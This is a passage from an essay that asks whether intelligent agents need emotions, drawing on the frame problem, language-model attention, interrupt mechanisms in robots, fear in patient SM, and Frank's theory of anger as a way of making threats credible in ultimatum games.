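Ransom argues that an agent cannot recognise which situation it is in by attending to whatever arouses a feeling, because the same thing arouses different feelings in different situations. A knife is useful when one is making supper and frightening in the hand of an attacker. The prospect of a test feels different to a student who has studied and one who hasn't. Darwin noticed that soup caught in a man's beard is disgusting, though neither soup nor beards usually are. So before a person can have the appropriate feeling about the knife, some other mechanism must already have identified whether someone is cooking or attacking. Ransom concludes that this mechanism solves this part of the problem without any help from emotion.

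One reply is that some feelings don't depend on the situation. A rabbit that sees a hawk swooping towards it runs, whatever it was doing before. Ransom answers that very few things affect humans the way hawks affect rabbits, since most of what we deal with is good in some ways and bad in others. The rabbit's flight is also close to a reflex, whereas the frame problem is about how an agent responds flexibly to changing situations.

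The objection refutes the claim that emotion solves the problem alone, but the conclusion that emotion doesn't even help seems too strong. A feeling can start before recognition is complete. Someone who arrives at a party may feel uneasy without knowing why, look around more carefully, and realise that everyone is wearing black and this is a wake. Some process had to pick up the cues that caused the unease, as Ransom would insist. But the unease then directed attention to further cues, which helped the guest recognise the situation.

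Majeed suggests another way emotion could help. The system that produces quick emotional reactions may not use what the person is thinking at that moment, but may still have learned from earlier experience. If so, it can respond to context without working it out on the spot. Majeed admits that this fails when a problem is genuinely new, because the system has never learned the cues that matter. A person has to think about such a problem slowly, using everything they know. This is a large concession, since coping with new situations is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

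Ransom also concedes that when the situation is already clear, emotions plausibly help by removing bad options quickly, as one set of shortcuts among many. But even then, emotions can't do all the filtering. Most people never consider taking a private helicopter to work because they don't have one, not because they would dislike it. Many decisions arouse little feeling. People also choose to watch frightening films and avoid cigarettes they would enjoy, so a good or bad feeling doesn't determine what they choose.

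Damasio's patients provide some of Ransom's best evidence. They supposedly reason without somatic markers, yet in the laboratory these patients, including Elliot, found sensible solutions to problems that had countless irrelevant answers. If people needed markers to find what is relevant, the patients should have produced long lists of useless suggestions.

### Seager's defence

Seager is more favourable to de Sousa and describes emotions as mechanisms that capture attention. A red light on the instrument panel can terrify a pilot instantly. Nobody is born afraid of red lights, so training must have attached an old reaction to a new trigger. De Sousa called the patterns behind such reactions "paradigm scenarios". Children learn from daily life which kinds of event go with which emotions, and stories and culture later refine what they have learned. Seager, who fears spiders, trembles just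 to think about a video of South American children calmly catching and roasting giant tarantulas.

This account also explains some serious mistakes. Seager retells the story of a man who cleaned petrol tankers by filling them with water to drive out the vapour. He could not see how high the water had risen, so he lit a cigarette lighter to look. He missed the very easy inference that the flame could ignite the vapour. Seager thinks people usually rely on a quick emotional signal to bring such facts to mind, and that this signal is sometimes absent.

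The story fits equally well with a failure of memory or attention unrelated to emotion. Seager also acknowledges "a big assumption" in the account, that these mechanisms direct attention to what really is relevant. That is most of what a solution to the frame problem has to explain. Seager's answer relies partly on natural selection. Animals whose feelings drew them to the wrong things tended to die, and later learning built on the feelings that survived. This reasonably explains how emotional reactions became reliable, but it applies to any mechanism that success and failure can shape, including one in a machine.

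### How AI systems pick out what matters

Most current language models use a method called attention. Suppose a model controls the tea robot and has read three notes: Ana is coming at four, the teapot is blue, and Ana can't drink milk. It is now deciding what to put in Ana's cup. The model represents its current position in the text as one list of numbers and each earlier piece of text as another. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results to get a score for each piece, then turns the scores into weights:

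weight of a piece = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all pieces

If the note about milk scores 4, the note about the time 2 and the note about the teapot 0, their weights are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The model then combines information from the notes in these proportions. A real model does this many times for fragments of words, with different scores each time. It learns in training that milk matters more than the colour of the teapot, without anyone writing a rule for it. The model predicts text, and whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers that produce the scores.

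This is an unexpected answer to de Sousa's paradox. The model examines everything in front of it, but each examination is only a little arithmetic. For a text of 1,000 words, comparing every word with every earlier one takes about 500,000 comparisons, which a modern chip can do in a fraction of a second. The model also does not go through the facts it learned in training one by one. They are spread through its internal numbers, and learning one more fact about tea does not make a model of a given size slower to produce the next word.

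Attention covers only the text the model has read. If the fact about Ana and milk is in an unopened email, the model has to decide to open the email, which is a search problem. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, shows how training can guide a search. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead by brute force would mean considering about 10²⁴ sequences. AlphaGo used one trained network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. If the first network narrows the choice to five moves each time, fewer than ten million sequences remain. The two networks provide the strategy and the test that Evans assigned to emotion.

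An AI system can learn to treat different things as relevant than people do. Seager describes an image classifier that correctly identified pictures of a volcano, some foxes, bananas and an ambulance. After researchers changed the pictures in ways almost too small for a person to see, it labelled every one of them a mushroom. The system had been relying on features that people would consider irrelevant. Seager's other examples, including GPT-3's statement that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, come from systems that are now years out of date, but a system that usually picks out the right things may still do so in a way that fails in unusual cases.

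A believer could also say that language models can tell what is relevant only because they learn from text by people whose emotions determined what was worth writing about. This may well be true, but an ability that came from people with emotions can be used without them, just as a person can learn from a frightened friend which dogs to avoid without ever becoming frightened. And AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned which moves deserve attention by playing against itself, without studying human games, though a board game is far simpler than a kitchen.

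### Evidence from open-ended work

Board games have fixed rules, so they are weak evidence about relevance in general. Paid work is better evidence. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

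To complete such a project, an agent has to work out which of the client's files and wishes matter and which of countless possible steps to take. De Sousa's argument implies that this should paralyse a system without emotion, but a system that succeeds on two projects in five is not paralysed. It still fails on most of them, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it missed something relevant or lacked the skill to do what it knew was needed. A freelance project also comes with a description of the job, so the agent knows from the start what kind of situation it is in. The index therefore mainly tests the part of the problem that Ransom thinks emotion can help with.

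Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments. Many computer scientists believed that the time needed to solve the problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted this by presenting a faster algorithm. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input.

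With no human input, the model had to find the useful ideas among all the mathematics it had learned. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that in science anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else, and he considered this a fundamental barrier to explaining such thinking as computation. In this case a computer found the relevant ideas. However, 3-SAT is a precisely stated problem, and a proof can settle whether an algorithm for it works. A robot that enters an unfamiliar house has neither advantage. One success is also poor evidence of how many false starts a system needs.

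As with the gambling task, these results are weaker evidence for the sceptic if the models have functional emotions. Attention itself is not an emotion in Goldenberg and Gross's sense, because the model recalculates the attention weights for every fragment of text and nothing has to persist. But the model might also have other states that do persist and affect what it attends to.

### Whether relevance requires emotion

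"Find what is relevant" is too vague to score as it stands. A better version would put a robot in a series of unfamiliar houses and ask it to serve tea. Sometimes the situation would change without warning, for example because the guest has fallen asleep or the party turns out to be a wake. The score would depend on whether the robot did what the household needed, how long it took, and what it broke. Neither the task nor the scoring refers to the robot's emotions, so the first condition is easy to meet.

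The second problem is harder for de Sousa's defenders. If an emotion is whatever makes some things stand out, then attention weights and search engine rankings are emotions. Seager comes close to this view by holding that all perception is emotional perception. The claim that finding what is relevant takes emotion becomes interesting again if "emotion" means a bodily signal or a sustained reorganisation of the mind, but then its defenders have to explain why only such a state could pick out what is relevant.

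Damasio's patients are the closest thing to a test of the third condition. They lost much of their emotion but could still generate relevant options, which counts against the view that finding what is relevant requires emotion. The evidence is limited, because they kept some emotions and the laboratory problems told them what situation to consider. Their troubles at home might include failures to notice that the situation had changed.

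On the fourth condition, attention and trained search already work as substitutes when the situation is known. They need a lot of data, though. Developers train language models on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, while people learn what matters from much less experience. If emotions are part of the reason, they are a real advantage. But other differences between brains and language models could also explain the gap, and nobody has shown that a machine must have emotions to learn as efficiently.

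There is less evidence that these substitutes can recognise an unfamiliar situation. But the case for emotion is also weakest here, because a feeling that depends on the situation can't be the only way to recognise it, and quick learned reactions fail when the cues are new. A stronger argument may be that emotion is needed once an agent has noticed a change and has very little time to respond.

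## Switching goals when something urgent happens

A cook who is reading a recipe when a pan catches fire has to stop reading at once. Any agent that has several goals but can attend to only a few things at a time faces this problem, because danger may appear while it is busy with something else. Herbert Simon, a psychologist and pioneer of AI, argued that emotion makes people drop one goal for a more urgent one. Other researchers have since argued that a capable robot would have emotions for the same reason, or even that it could not do without them.

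### Simon's interrupt mechanism

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) was a reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs lacked emotions and pursued one goal at a time, whereas human thinking involves feelings and serves many motives at once. Simon agreed that this was true of existing programs and tried to show how to add what was missing.

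Simon assumed that the mind can do only a few things at a time but can still serve many goals by putting them in a queue. This works if the goals take up a small part of the available time and arise early enough. Hunger, for example, has to start long before starvation, to leave time for finding food. The mind also needs rules for when to stop working on a goal. It can stop when it has achieved the goal or come close enough, when it has tried every method it knows (which Simon called discouragement), or when time runs out and it takes the best option so far (which he called impatience). Chess programs already had rules like the last two, and "impatience" is the same as a two-minute timer on choosing a date. Simon concluded that a system can handle many goals without any special mechanism for emotion.

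The queue fails when a new goal cannot wait. Simon therefore argued that a system with urgent needs must have an interrupt mechanism. One part of the mechanism checks for urgent needs while the rest of the system works, though a single processor can do both by switching quickly between them. The other part can set the current goal aside, either permanently or until the emergency is over. Simon thought three kinds of things trigger the mechanism in people: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as severe thirst, and memories that arouse anxiety.

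A sudden loud noise makes a person switch goals, arouses the body and produces a feeling. Simon thought that the change of goals caused the arousal, which caused the feeling. As evidence, he cited animals that still behaved emotionally after losing many of the nerve connections through which the brain arouses the body. In his paper's conclusion, he equated interruption with emotion, referring to "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion".

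Simon seems right that a limited system with urgent needs must be able to interrupt itself. It is more doubtful that such interruptions are emotions, at least in machines, and Simon said that he was writing about human behaviour, not about what computers can do. One of his own examples is EPAM, a program from the early 1960s that simulated how people memorise nonsense syllables. EPAM interrupted what it was doing to attend to a new syllable when one appeared, so if every interruption is an emotion, EPAM had emotions.

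Simon's remarks about learning also support the sceptic. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. A skilled cyclist handles the same road better while talking, with fewer interruptions and less emotion. Simon inferred that emotion accompanies urgent needs that are unexpected and unfamiliar, so it may matter most to an agent that has not yet learned what to do.

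### Alarms and their side effects

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, applied a similar argument to machines. They held that emotions involve one motive disturbing the processes that other motives started. For example, a robot may be planning a route when a rock falls towards it. Planning is too slow to save it, so the robot needs an alarm, a process that reacts to simple patterns and can redirect the whole system immediately. Sloman describes alarms as "fast and therefore relatively stupid". The alarm has no time to check whether the dark shape overhead is a rock or a shadow, so it will sometimes interrupt the robot when there is no danger. Sloman adds that different alarms could produce different emotions, depending on what triggers them and which parts of the system they affect.

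Sloman later corrected this, saying that the robot needs only the alarm and that emotional states are a side effect. Similarly, a smoke detector sensitive enough to catch a fire early will also go off when someone burns toast. People have to put up with these false alarms to get the detector's protection, even though the false alarms themselves don't protect anybody.

This correction is convincing for some emotional states but not for others. Sloman describes emotional states as involving the "interruption or modulation of one process by another". If any such interruption counts, the robot is in an emotional state when it abandons its route to dodge the rock. That state is not a side effect, because the robot could not have dodged without interrupting its planning. Sloman can call emotion a side effect only if he means something more than the interruption, such as a disturbance that continues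 after the rock has landed and keeps the robot from returning to its route. Such a disturbance is closer to what people mean by being upset, and the robot would be better off without it.

### Dividing time among goals

The physicist Claudius Gros goes further than Simon or Sloman, suggesting in *Emotional control* (2011) that emotional control may be indispensable to any universal intelligence. He focuses more on how an agent decides what to do next when nobody tells it than on emergencies. In principle, the agent could use a single measure of value for its whole life and always calculate which action would score highest. Gros doubts that this will ever be practical, because an agent knows very little about the future, many prediction problems are too hard to solve exactly, and time and computing power will always be scarce. Emotions offer an approximate solution by setting the agent's current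 aim. For instance, a parent playing chess with a child may be trying to lose without making it obvious.

Gros later designed a simple program of this kind in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*. The program chooses which game to play next, and after each game it rates the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. A game might count as boring if the program's chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout. The program also has a "character", the mix of experiences it aims for, and adjusts how often it plays each game to match.

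Suppose its character is 50% satisfying, 30% challenging and 20% boring, and its experience so far is as follows:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Chess | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If it plays each game half the time, its experiences will be (40 + 60) ÷ 2 = 50% satisfying, (50 + 10) ÷ 2 = 30% challenging and (10 + 30) ÷ 2 = 20% boring, which is exactly the mix it wants.

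This design is appealing because the same three ratings can apply to activities the programmer never thought of. But it would work equally well if the ratings were called A, B and C. Human boredom makes a person restless during a dull game, whereas this program rates a game only after finishing it, so it would not stop midway for an emergency such as a fire.

Gros's argument from scarce resources shows that an agent needs an approximate way to divide its time, but not that this method has to be emotional. A timetable is also an approximation, though a less flexible one. Gros also found it implausible that a hyper-intelligent robot would wait without emotion in a corner until its human boss called. Today's language models do wait for a request before acting, but Gros could fairly answer that users choose the models' goals, so the models don't face the problem that emotions are supposed to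 solve.

### The woman who was not afraid of snakes

If people need fear to respond to danger, someone without fear should respond badly. The best-known case is SM, a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that severely damaged her amygdala on both sides. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) report in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* that she has normal intelligence, memory, language and perception.

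SM had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. When they took her to an exotic pet shop, she went straight to the snakes and held one for more than three minutes. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger ones, although an employee kept telling her they were not safe, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious.

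In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark and frightened an actor dressed as a monster by poking the actor in the head. She found scary films entertaining but said that most people would probably be frightened by them. Other films made her laugh or cry out in disgust, so she still had other emotions.

SM has also been held up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembered being upset and angry but not afraid, and in many of these situations she acted without any sense of urgency. Feinstein and colleagues write that she has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations, and they think this has probably contributed to how often her life has been at risk. That seems likely, but she also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, and the researchers did not compare her with her neighbours.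 We also don't know whether fear would have helped her once someone was pointing a gun at her. It might have made her run, or do something rash, as an ordinary fright would have made Damasio's patient brake on the ice.

### Panic without an amygdala

SM could still feel fear. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes an experiment in which she and two other women with amygdala damage took one deep breath of a gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. SM cried for help. According to WGBH's *What makes you feel fear* (2013), she later described the feeling as "Panic mostly, 'cause I didn't know what the hell was going on."

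Only three of 12 healthy people panicked when they breathed the same gas. However, many of the healthy participants had started to sweat and their heart rates had risen before they inhaled it, while the patients had not been afraid. The British Psychological Society's *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (2013) adds that the patients panicked again when the researchers repeated the test, but stayed calm when they breathed ordinary air through the mask.

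According to the researchers, danger signals from inside the body can reach the brainstem and other regions without passing through the amygdala, while the sight or sound of danger normally depends on it. In Simon's terms, SM's interrupt mechanism works for urgent bodily needs but not for most threats in the outside world. She can therefore feel fear, and the human brain seems to have more than one mechanism for producing it.

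SM's visit to the pet shop is good evidence that knowing about a danger is not always enough to make a person avoid it. She could say that the snakes were dangerous, but she touched them anyway. The patients who knew which decks of cards were bad and still chose them had a similar problem. Fear probably helps most people act on such knowledge, but other things can too. People keep their fingers out of electrical sockets every day without feeling afraid. Someone who thinks emotions are necessary might say that they learned the habit through fear, but a parent's instructions and a little practice could also have been enough.

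SM's behaviour is harder to interpret because she was curious about the snakes and felt a strong urge to touch them. If the damage increased that urge as well as removing her fear, the missing fear may explain only part of what she did. Other cases of amygdala damage are less clear than hers. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, a review of research on how people share each other's emotions, mentions a patient who expressed a normal range of emotion, and infant monkeys that showed more fear than other monkeys when they met members of their own species.

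### A robot with three tasks

An engineer can give a machine what SM seems to lack, a direct connection between detecting a danger and acting on it. Suppose a household robot can do only one thing at a time and has these tasks:

| Task | Arises at | Takes | Deadline | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the dishes | minute 0 | 30 minutes | minute 90 | low |
| Bring medicine | minute 10 | 3 minutes | minute 20 | medium |
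| Smother a burning pan | minute 12 | 1 minute | minute 14 | high |

If the robot takes the tasks in the order they arise, it finishes the dishes at minute 30, brings the medicine at minute 33, and reaches the pan 19 minutes after the deadline for putting it out. A priority queue, a waiting list sorted by importance, puts the pan ahead of the medicine. But it does not interrupt a task that has already begun, so the robot still washes dishes until minute 30 and misses the deadline.

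The robot also needs an interrupt. In a computer, a hardware interrupt is a signal from a device, such as a keyboard, that makes the processor stop its current task, save its place and run a short program to deal with the device. A heat sensor above the stove could send such a signal. With interrupts, the robot leaves the dishes at minute 10 to fetch the medicine, leaves the medicine at minute 12 to smother the pan, and finishes with the pan at minute 13. It meets every deadline, delivering the medicine at minute 14 and the last clean plate at minute 34.

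A less alarming task should sometimes come first. If the medicine were due at minute 13, stopping to put out the fire in the pan would make it a minute late. By finishing the medicine first, the robot could deliver it on time and still put out the fire by minute 14. A scheduler that compares deadlines would find this order, while a frightened person might well run to the pan first.

Interrupts can also go wrong in a way that resembles panic. Simon observed that a stimulus that keeps interrupting a person can prevent an organised response to it. Likewise, a faulty sensor that sends thousands of signals a second can keep a computer too busy to do anything else. Programmers deal with this by making the computer ignore further signals from a device until it has handled the first. This supports Sloman's view that the harmful disturbance can be separated from the useful interruption, at least in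 simple machines.

### Whether the interrupt is an emotion

Simon's equation implies that the robot has an emotion when the heat sensor interrupts it, but also that a laptop has one whenever someone presses a key. Dylan Evans, who later proposed the search hypothesis, raised a related objection in *Rethinking Emotion* (2000), which was that the classical computer-based models of emotion provided no way to distinguish emotion from cognition. Evans proposed an "interruption theory" of emotion as a remedy, but any such theory needs a criterion for which interruptions are emotional.

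Goldenberg and Gross define an emotion as a sustained reorganisation of several systems. This excludes the keystroke, and probably also the robot's response to the pan, since the robot changes tasks but otherwise works as before. A more elaborate robot might turn all its cameras to the stove, settle for rougher plans, move faster, and accept a scratched worktop. It might stay in this state for several minutes in case the fire started again. This would be very close to a functional emotion, and it would be reasonable to call it fear.

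The most plausible version of the claim is that any limited agent would need such a state in a bad enough emergency, when it has to devote all its resources to one problem. But this depends on the agent being limited, and machines need not have the same limits as people. A building with sprinklers can put out a fire without turning off the heating, because separate equipment does each job. Similarly, a general intelligence could leave one copy of itself watching for danger while others worked. If all the copies shared one body, they would still have to agree on what to do with its hands, but they could keep thinking about other things.

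Calling the robot's state "fear" makes no difference to how well it handles the fire, but it can affect what people conclude about the robot. They may expect it to stay afraid after the fire is out, to fear harmless pans too, and to judge less well while afraid, as people can. Engineers can test for each of these effects, and the robot may have none of them. People may also conclude that the robot feels something and that it would be wrong to frighten it, but neither the sensor nor the change of plan is enough to establish that.

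### The emergency task and the four conditions

The task meets the first condition, because an examiner can give the robot points for each deadline it meets and subtract points for damage. The second condition rules out equating emotion, as Simon does, with the interruption of one goal by a more urgent one, because the task consists of such interruptions and would then require emotion by definition. Goldenberg and Gross's sense of "emotion" avoids this problem.

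SM comes closer to meeting the third condition than the patients with vmPFC damage, since her intelligence is normal and most of her other emotions are intact. But she has lost more than the feeling of fear. She has trouble recognising fear in other people's faces and learning to associate new things with danger, and in three months of keeping an electronic diary she consistently gave fear, guilt and shame the lowest possible rating. Holding a snake in a pet shop was not an emergency, and nobody has measured how quickly she changes goals in one either.

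The task fails the fourth condition when the designer knows what dangers to expect. A sensor, an interrupt and a priority list need few resources, and computers have used them for decades. An unfamiliar danger is harder to handle because the robot has to recognise it before it can stop washing the dishes and respond. Fear has the same limitation. People can't smell carbon monoxide, so a leak doesn't frighten them, and they buy detectors to warn them of it.

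## Making threats and promises that others believe

In the earlier cases, emotion was supposed to help people choose well, but with threats and promises it is supposed to help by making them do things they would reject if they calculated their own interests. Someone who takes revenge however much it harms them, or keeps a promise that no longer benefits them, may end up better off than someone who always acts in their own interest, as long as other people know in advance that they will act this way.

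### The commitment problem

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but will have no reason to keep the promise once free. Since both of them know this, the kidnapper may kill the victim even though both would prefer a release. This is a commitment problem, in which an agent would benefit from binding itself now to do something it will not want to do later. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, which the kidnapper could use as blackmail to keep the victim quiet.

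Threats raise the same problem. In an example from the economist Robert Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), a thief wants a $200 briefcase, and the owner would lose $300 in earnings by taking the thief to court. If the owner sues only when it makes financial sense, the thief can safely steal the briefcase. But if the thief expects the owner to be furious and sue anyway, the thief will leave it alone, and the owner won't lose the $300.

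Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Frank's book proposed that emotions solve such problems because anger commits people to carrying out threats, and guilt or gratitude commits them to keeping promises. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the theory from the game theory of credible threats and promises, through evolutionary biology and psychology, to recent experiments.

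### When a short temper pays

The ultimatum game puts numbers on this. A proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. They play once and cannot bargain. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1, so a proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9. If the proposer knows that the responder rejects anything below $4, the best offer is $4, which leaves the proposer $6. The responder's earnings therefore depend on what the proposer knows:

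| | Responder who accepts anything | Responder who rejects less than $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer knows the responder's disposition | $1 | $4 |
| Proposer assumes that everyone accepts anything | $1 | $0 |

A responder disposed to reject low offers gets $4 instead of $1 when the proposer knows about the disposition, and nothing instead of $1 when the proposer doesn't. If a fraction q of proposers can recognise it, the responder earns an average of 4q dollars, which is more than $1 when q is above one quarter. The responder can also lose money when the proposer has a temper too. If a proud proposer refuses to offer more than $3 to a responder who insists on $4, both get nothing.

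Responders earn the most by looking angry without being angry. A bluffer gets $4 from proposers who believe the display and still accepts $1 from those who don't. But the display stops working if too many responders bluff. Suppose a fraction b of angry-looking responders are bluffing. A proposer who offers them $4 keeps $6 for certain, while one who offers $1 keeps $9 from each bluffer and nothing from the rest, for an average of $9b. The low offer is better when b is above two-thirds, so proposers will then offer $1 even to responders who really are angry.

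Frank's argument therefore depends on emotional displays being hard to fake. As Collins summarises it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, if people could easily copy the displays, others would stop relying on them. The numbers above suggest a weaker conclusion. Proposers should still respond to an angry face when six in ten are bluffs, so people's responses to anger don't show that most of it is sincere.

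Guilt can similarly make promises believable. In the trust game, an investor can send $10 to a trustee, and the experimenter triples it to $30. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, so an investor who knows this keeps the $10. If the investor can see that guilt would make the trustee return $15, the investor sends the money and both end up with $15.

### Whether anger overrides calculation

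A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books sees an apparent paradox in the claim that calculating, selfish people would do worse for themselves than emotional ones. We can resolve it by distinguishing between choosing a disposition and choosing an act. If a pill made people reject low offers, and every proposer could see who had taken it, a calculating responder should take the pill, but one who hadn't taken it should accept an offer of $1.

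The philosopher David Gauthier thought that rational agents could do without the pill by adopting a policy of "constrained maximization" and sticking to it. But a responder who wants only money still has every reason to abandon the policy when offered the $1. Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel's *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that Frank's theory relies on a version of Gauthier's idea, and that critics have refuted that idea.

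Frank's theory can avoid this difficulty if anger changes what the responder wants. Collins, in *Emotions*, describes anger and guilt as changing the payoffs of the game. Suppose that accepting an insulting $1 feels as bad as losing $3. Anger then adds a $3 loss to the responder's calculation rather than overriding the calculation. Accepting is worth 1 − 3 = −$2 to the responder and rejecting is worth $0, so the responder rejects the offer.

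This makes the theory more consistent but less useful to someone who thinks intelligence needs emotion. The extra term is a preference against accepting insulting offers. In humans it may come from anger, but a programmer can give a machine the same preference by subtracting 3 from the value of an unfair offer, without making the machine angry.

### How people play

In the ultimatum game, proposers usually offer 30–50% of the money, and responders tend to reject offers below about 30%, according to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) scanned responders' brains and found that unfair offers increased activity in the anterior insula, which they associate with emotion, and in a region they associate with cognition. The insula was more active when people went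 on to reject an unfair offer. This suggests that emotion contributes to rejection, though the activity could also accompany a decision made for other reasons.

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports an experiment comparing the ultimatum game with the "impunity game", in which a responder who rejects an offer gives up their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. People rejected fewer offers when rejecting could not hurt the proposer, which suggests that they reject unfair offers largely to punish the proposer. If anger simply made people refuse bad offers, they should have refused them equally often in both games. The result doesn't rule out anger, since angry people often want to punish too, but it shows that rejection is not just an outburst.

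Laboratory research also shows that a disposition to reject unfair offers loses people money when nobody can see that they have it. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* reports that people with more cognitive control, measured partly by how well they could hold back a response, accepted unequal splits more often and earned the most money. Among anonymous strangers who will never meet again, rejecting an offer cannot improve later ones. The same self-control might be less profitable in a small town where everyone knows who puts up with bad treatment.

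### Patients who reject more

In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Koenigs and Tranel, 2007), participants responded to 22 proposers who offered various splits of $10. Patients with vmPFC damage, which often blunts emotion, rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people needed emotion to reject unfair offers.

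Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010), in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, give the acceptance rates of the seven patients and also report a nearly identical experiment with 47 male prisoners, whose overall pattern resembled that of healthy adults:

| Offer | Accepted by patients with vmPFC damage | Accepted by prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 62% | 83% |
| $2 | 26% | 56% |
| $1 | 5% | 52% |

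A proposer who offered $1 would keep an average of 0.52 × $9 = $4.68 when playing against the prisoners but only $0.45 against the patients. If proposers had known this, they would have had good reason to offer the patients more. The patients therefore had the disposition that is valuable according to Frank's theory.

Koenigs and Tranel explain the result by proposing that the vmPFC normally helps people control their anger, and that the patients could not control theirs. That would fit the patients' irritability. If they are right, the result supports Frank, because anger still causes the rejections.

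Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, tested another explanation, that the patients cared less about money they could not see. Seven patients played for €10 under three conditions. When a person made the offer on a screen, the patients rejected more unfair offers than healthy people did, as before. When the proposer also handed over the cash in an envelope, the difference disappeared. When a computer generated the offers at random, healthy people accepted more of them, but the patients rejected them as often as offers from people.

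The envelope had a large effect without making the offers any fairer, which uncontrolled anger at unfairness can't easily explain. The patients reported no more anger than healthy people, and unlike healthy people, they did not sweat more in response to unfair offers than to fair ones. Moretti and colleagues conclude that the damage weakens the appeal of abstract, future money. But the patients' own ratings show that they did feel angry, so these results don't show that people reject offers without feeling angry.

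Other evidence makes it hard to describe the patients as simply having too much or too little emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with this damage are unusually willing to endorse killing one person to save several, which researchers usually attribute to reduced emotion. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes a more recent study in which patients even accepted more unfair offers than healthy people did.

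The evidence about guilt fits Frank's theory better. Koenigs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients with vmPFC damage offered an average of 40% of the money when the other player could reject the offer. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, the patients gave only 9%. They evidently understood that a low offer might be rejected, but they shared little when rejection was impossible. Messimeris and colleagues also report that patients return less money as trustees, so an investor who knew this would have reason to send them less. However, one study found that such patients were more likely than others to contribute to a common fund, so the damage does not make people uncooperative in general.

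### Angry faces and spoken threats

*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* describes a direct test of whether anger makes threats more effective. Proposers in an ultimatum game read a demand while watching a film clip of an angry or neutral face. When the demand was for 70% of the money, which is hard to take seriously, proposers offered more if the face was angry. When the demand was for an even split, which most people would expect a responder to insist on, the face made no difference.

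Frank's theory predicts this pattern, because a threat that is already believable needs no support. But the experiment measured how faces affect proposers, not whether people who look angry reject more offers. To test that, researchers would have to film responders, record which offers they reject when they think nobody is watching, and pay some of them to look angrier than they are. If bluffers were as convincing as sincere responders, angry faces would be unreliable signs of who will reject an offer, even though they had changed what proposers offered.

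*Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which spoken threats influence behaviour through beliefs and emotions, sometimes dramatically, even where standard economic analysis predicts no effect. A responder who demanded $4 may be angrier about receiving $1 than one who kept quiet, and a proposer who expects this has a reason to take the demand seriously.

### Binding an agent without emotion

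People can also commit themselves in ways that don't depend on how they feel. A responder could sign an enforceable contract to pay $5 to a charity whenever they accept less than $4. They would then lose money by accepting any offer below $4. Accepting $3, for example, would leave them $2 worse off than rejecting it. A proposer who has seen the contract should offer $4, even if the responder is calm and interested only in money. Contracts require courts to enforce them, though, and the kidnapper's victim could not have used a contract.

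Reputation can work without courts. Suppose that rejecting $1 today persuades later proposers to offer $4. The responder loses $1 now and gains $3 in every later round. If there is always a probability p of another round, the expected gain is:

3p + 3p² + 3p³ + … = 3p ÷ (1 − p)

This is more than $1 when p is above one quarter. Self-interest is then enough to make the threat believable, provided the responder cares enough about later rounds. Many people don't, and Frank's explanation for emotion relies partly on this. As Collins describes it, people overvalue immediate rewards, and emotions evolved to counteract this. Guilt, for instance, makes cheating unpleasant now, before the loss of reputation has any effect. Emotions therefore help an impatient animal, but an engineer can build an agent that is patient to begin with.

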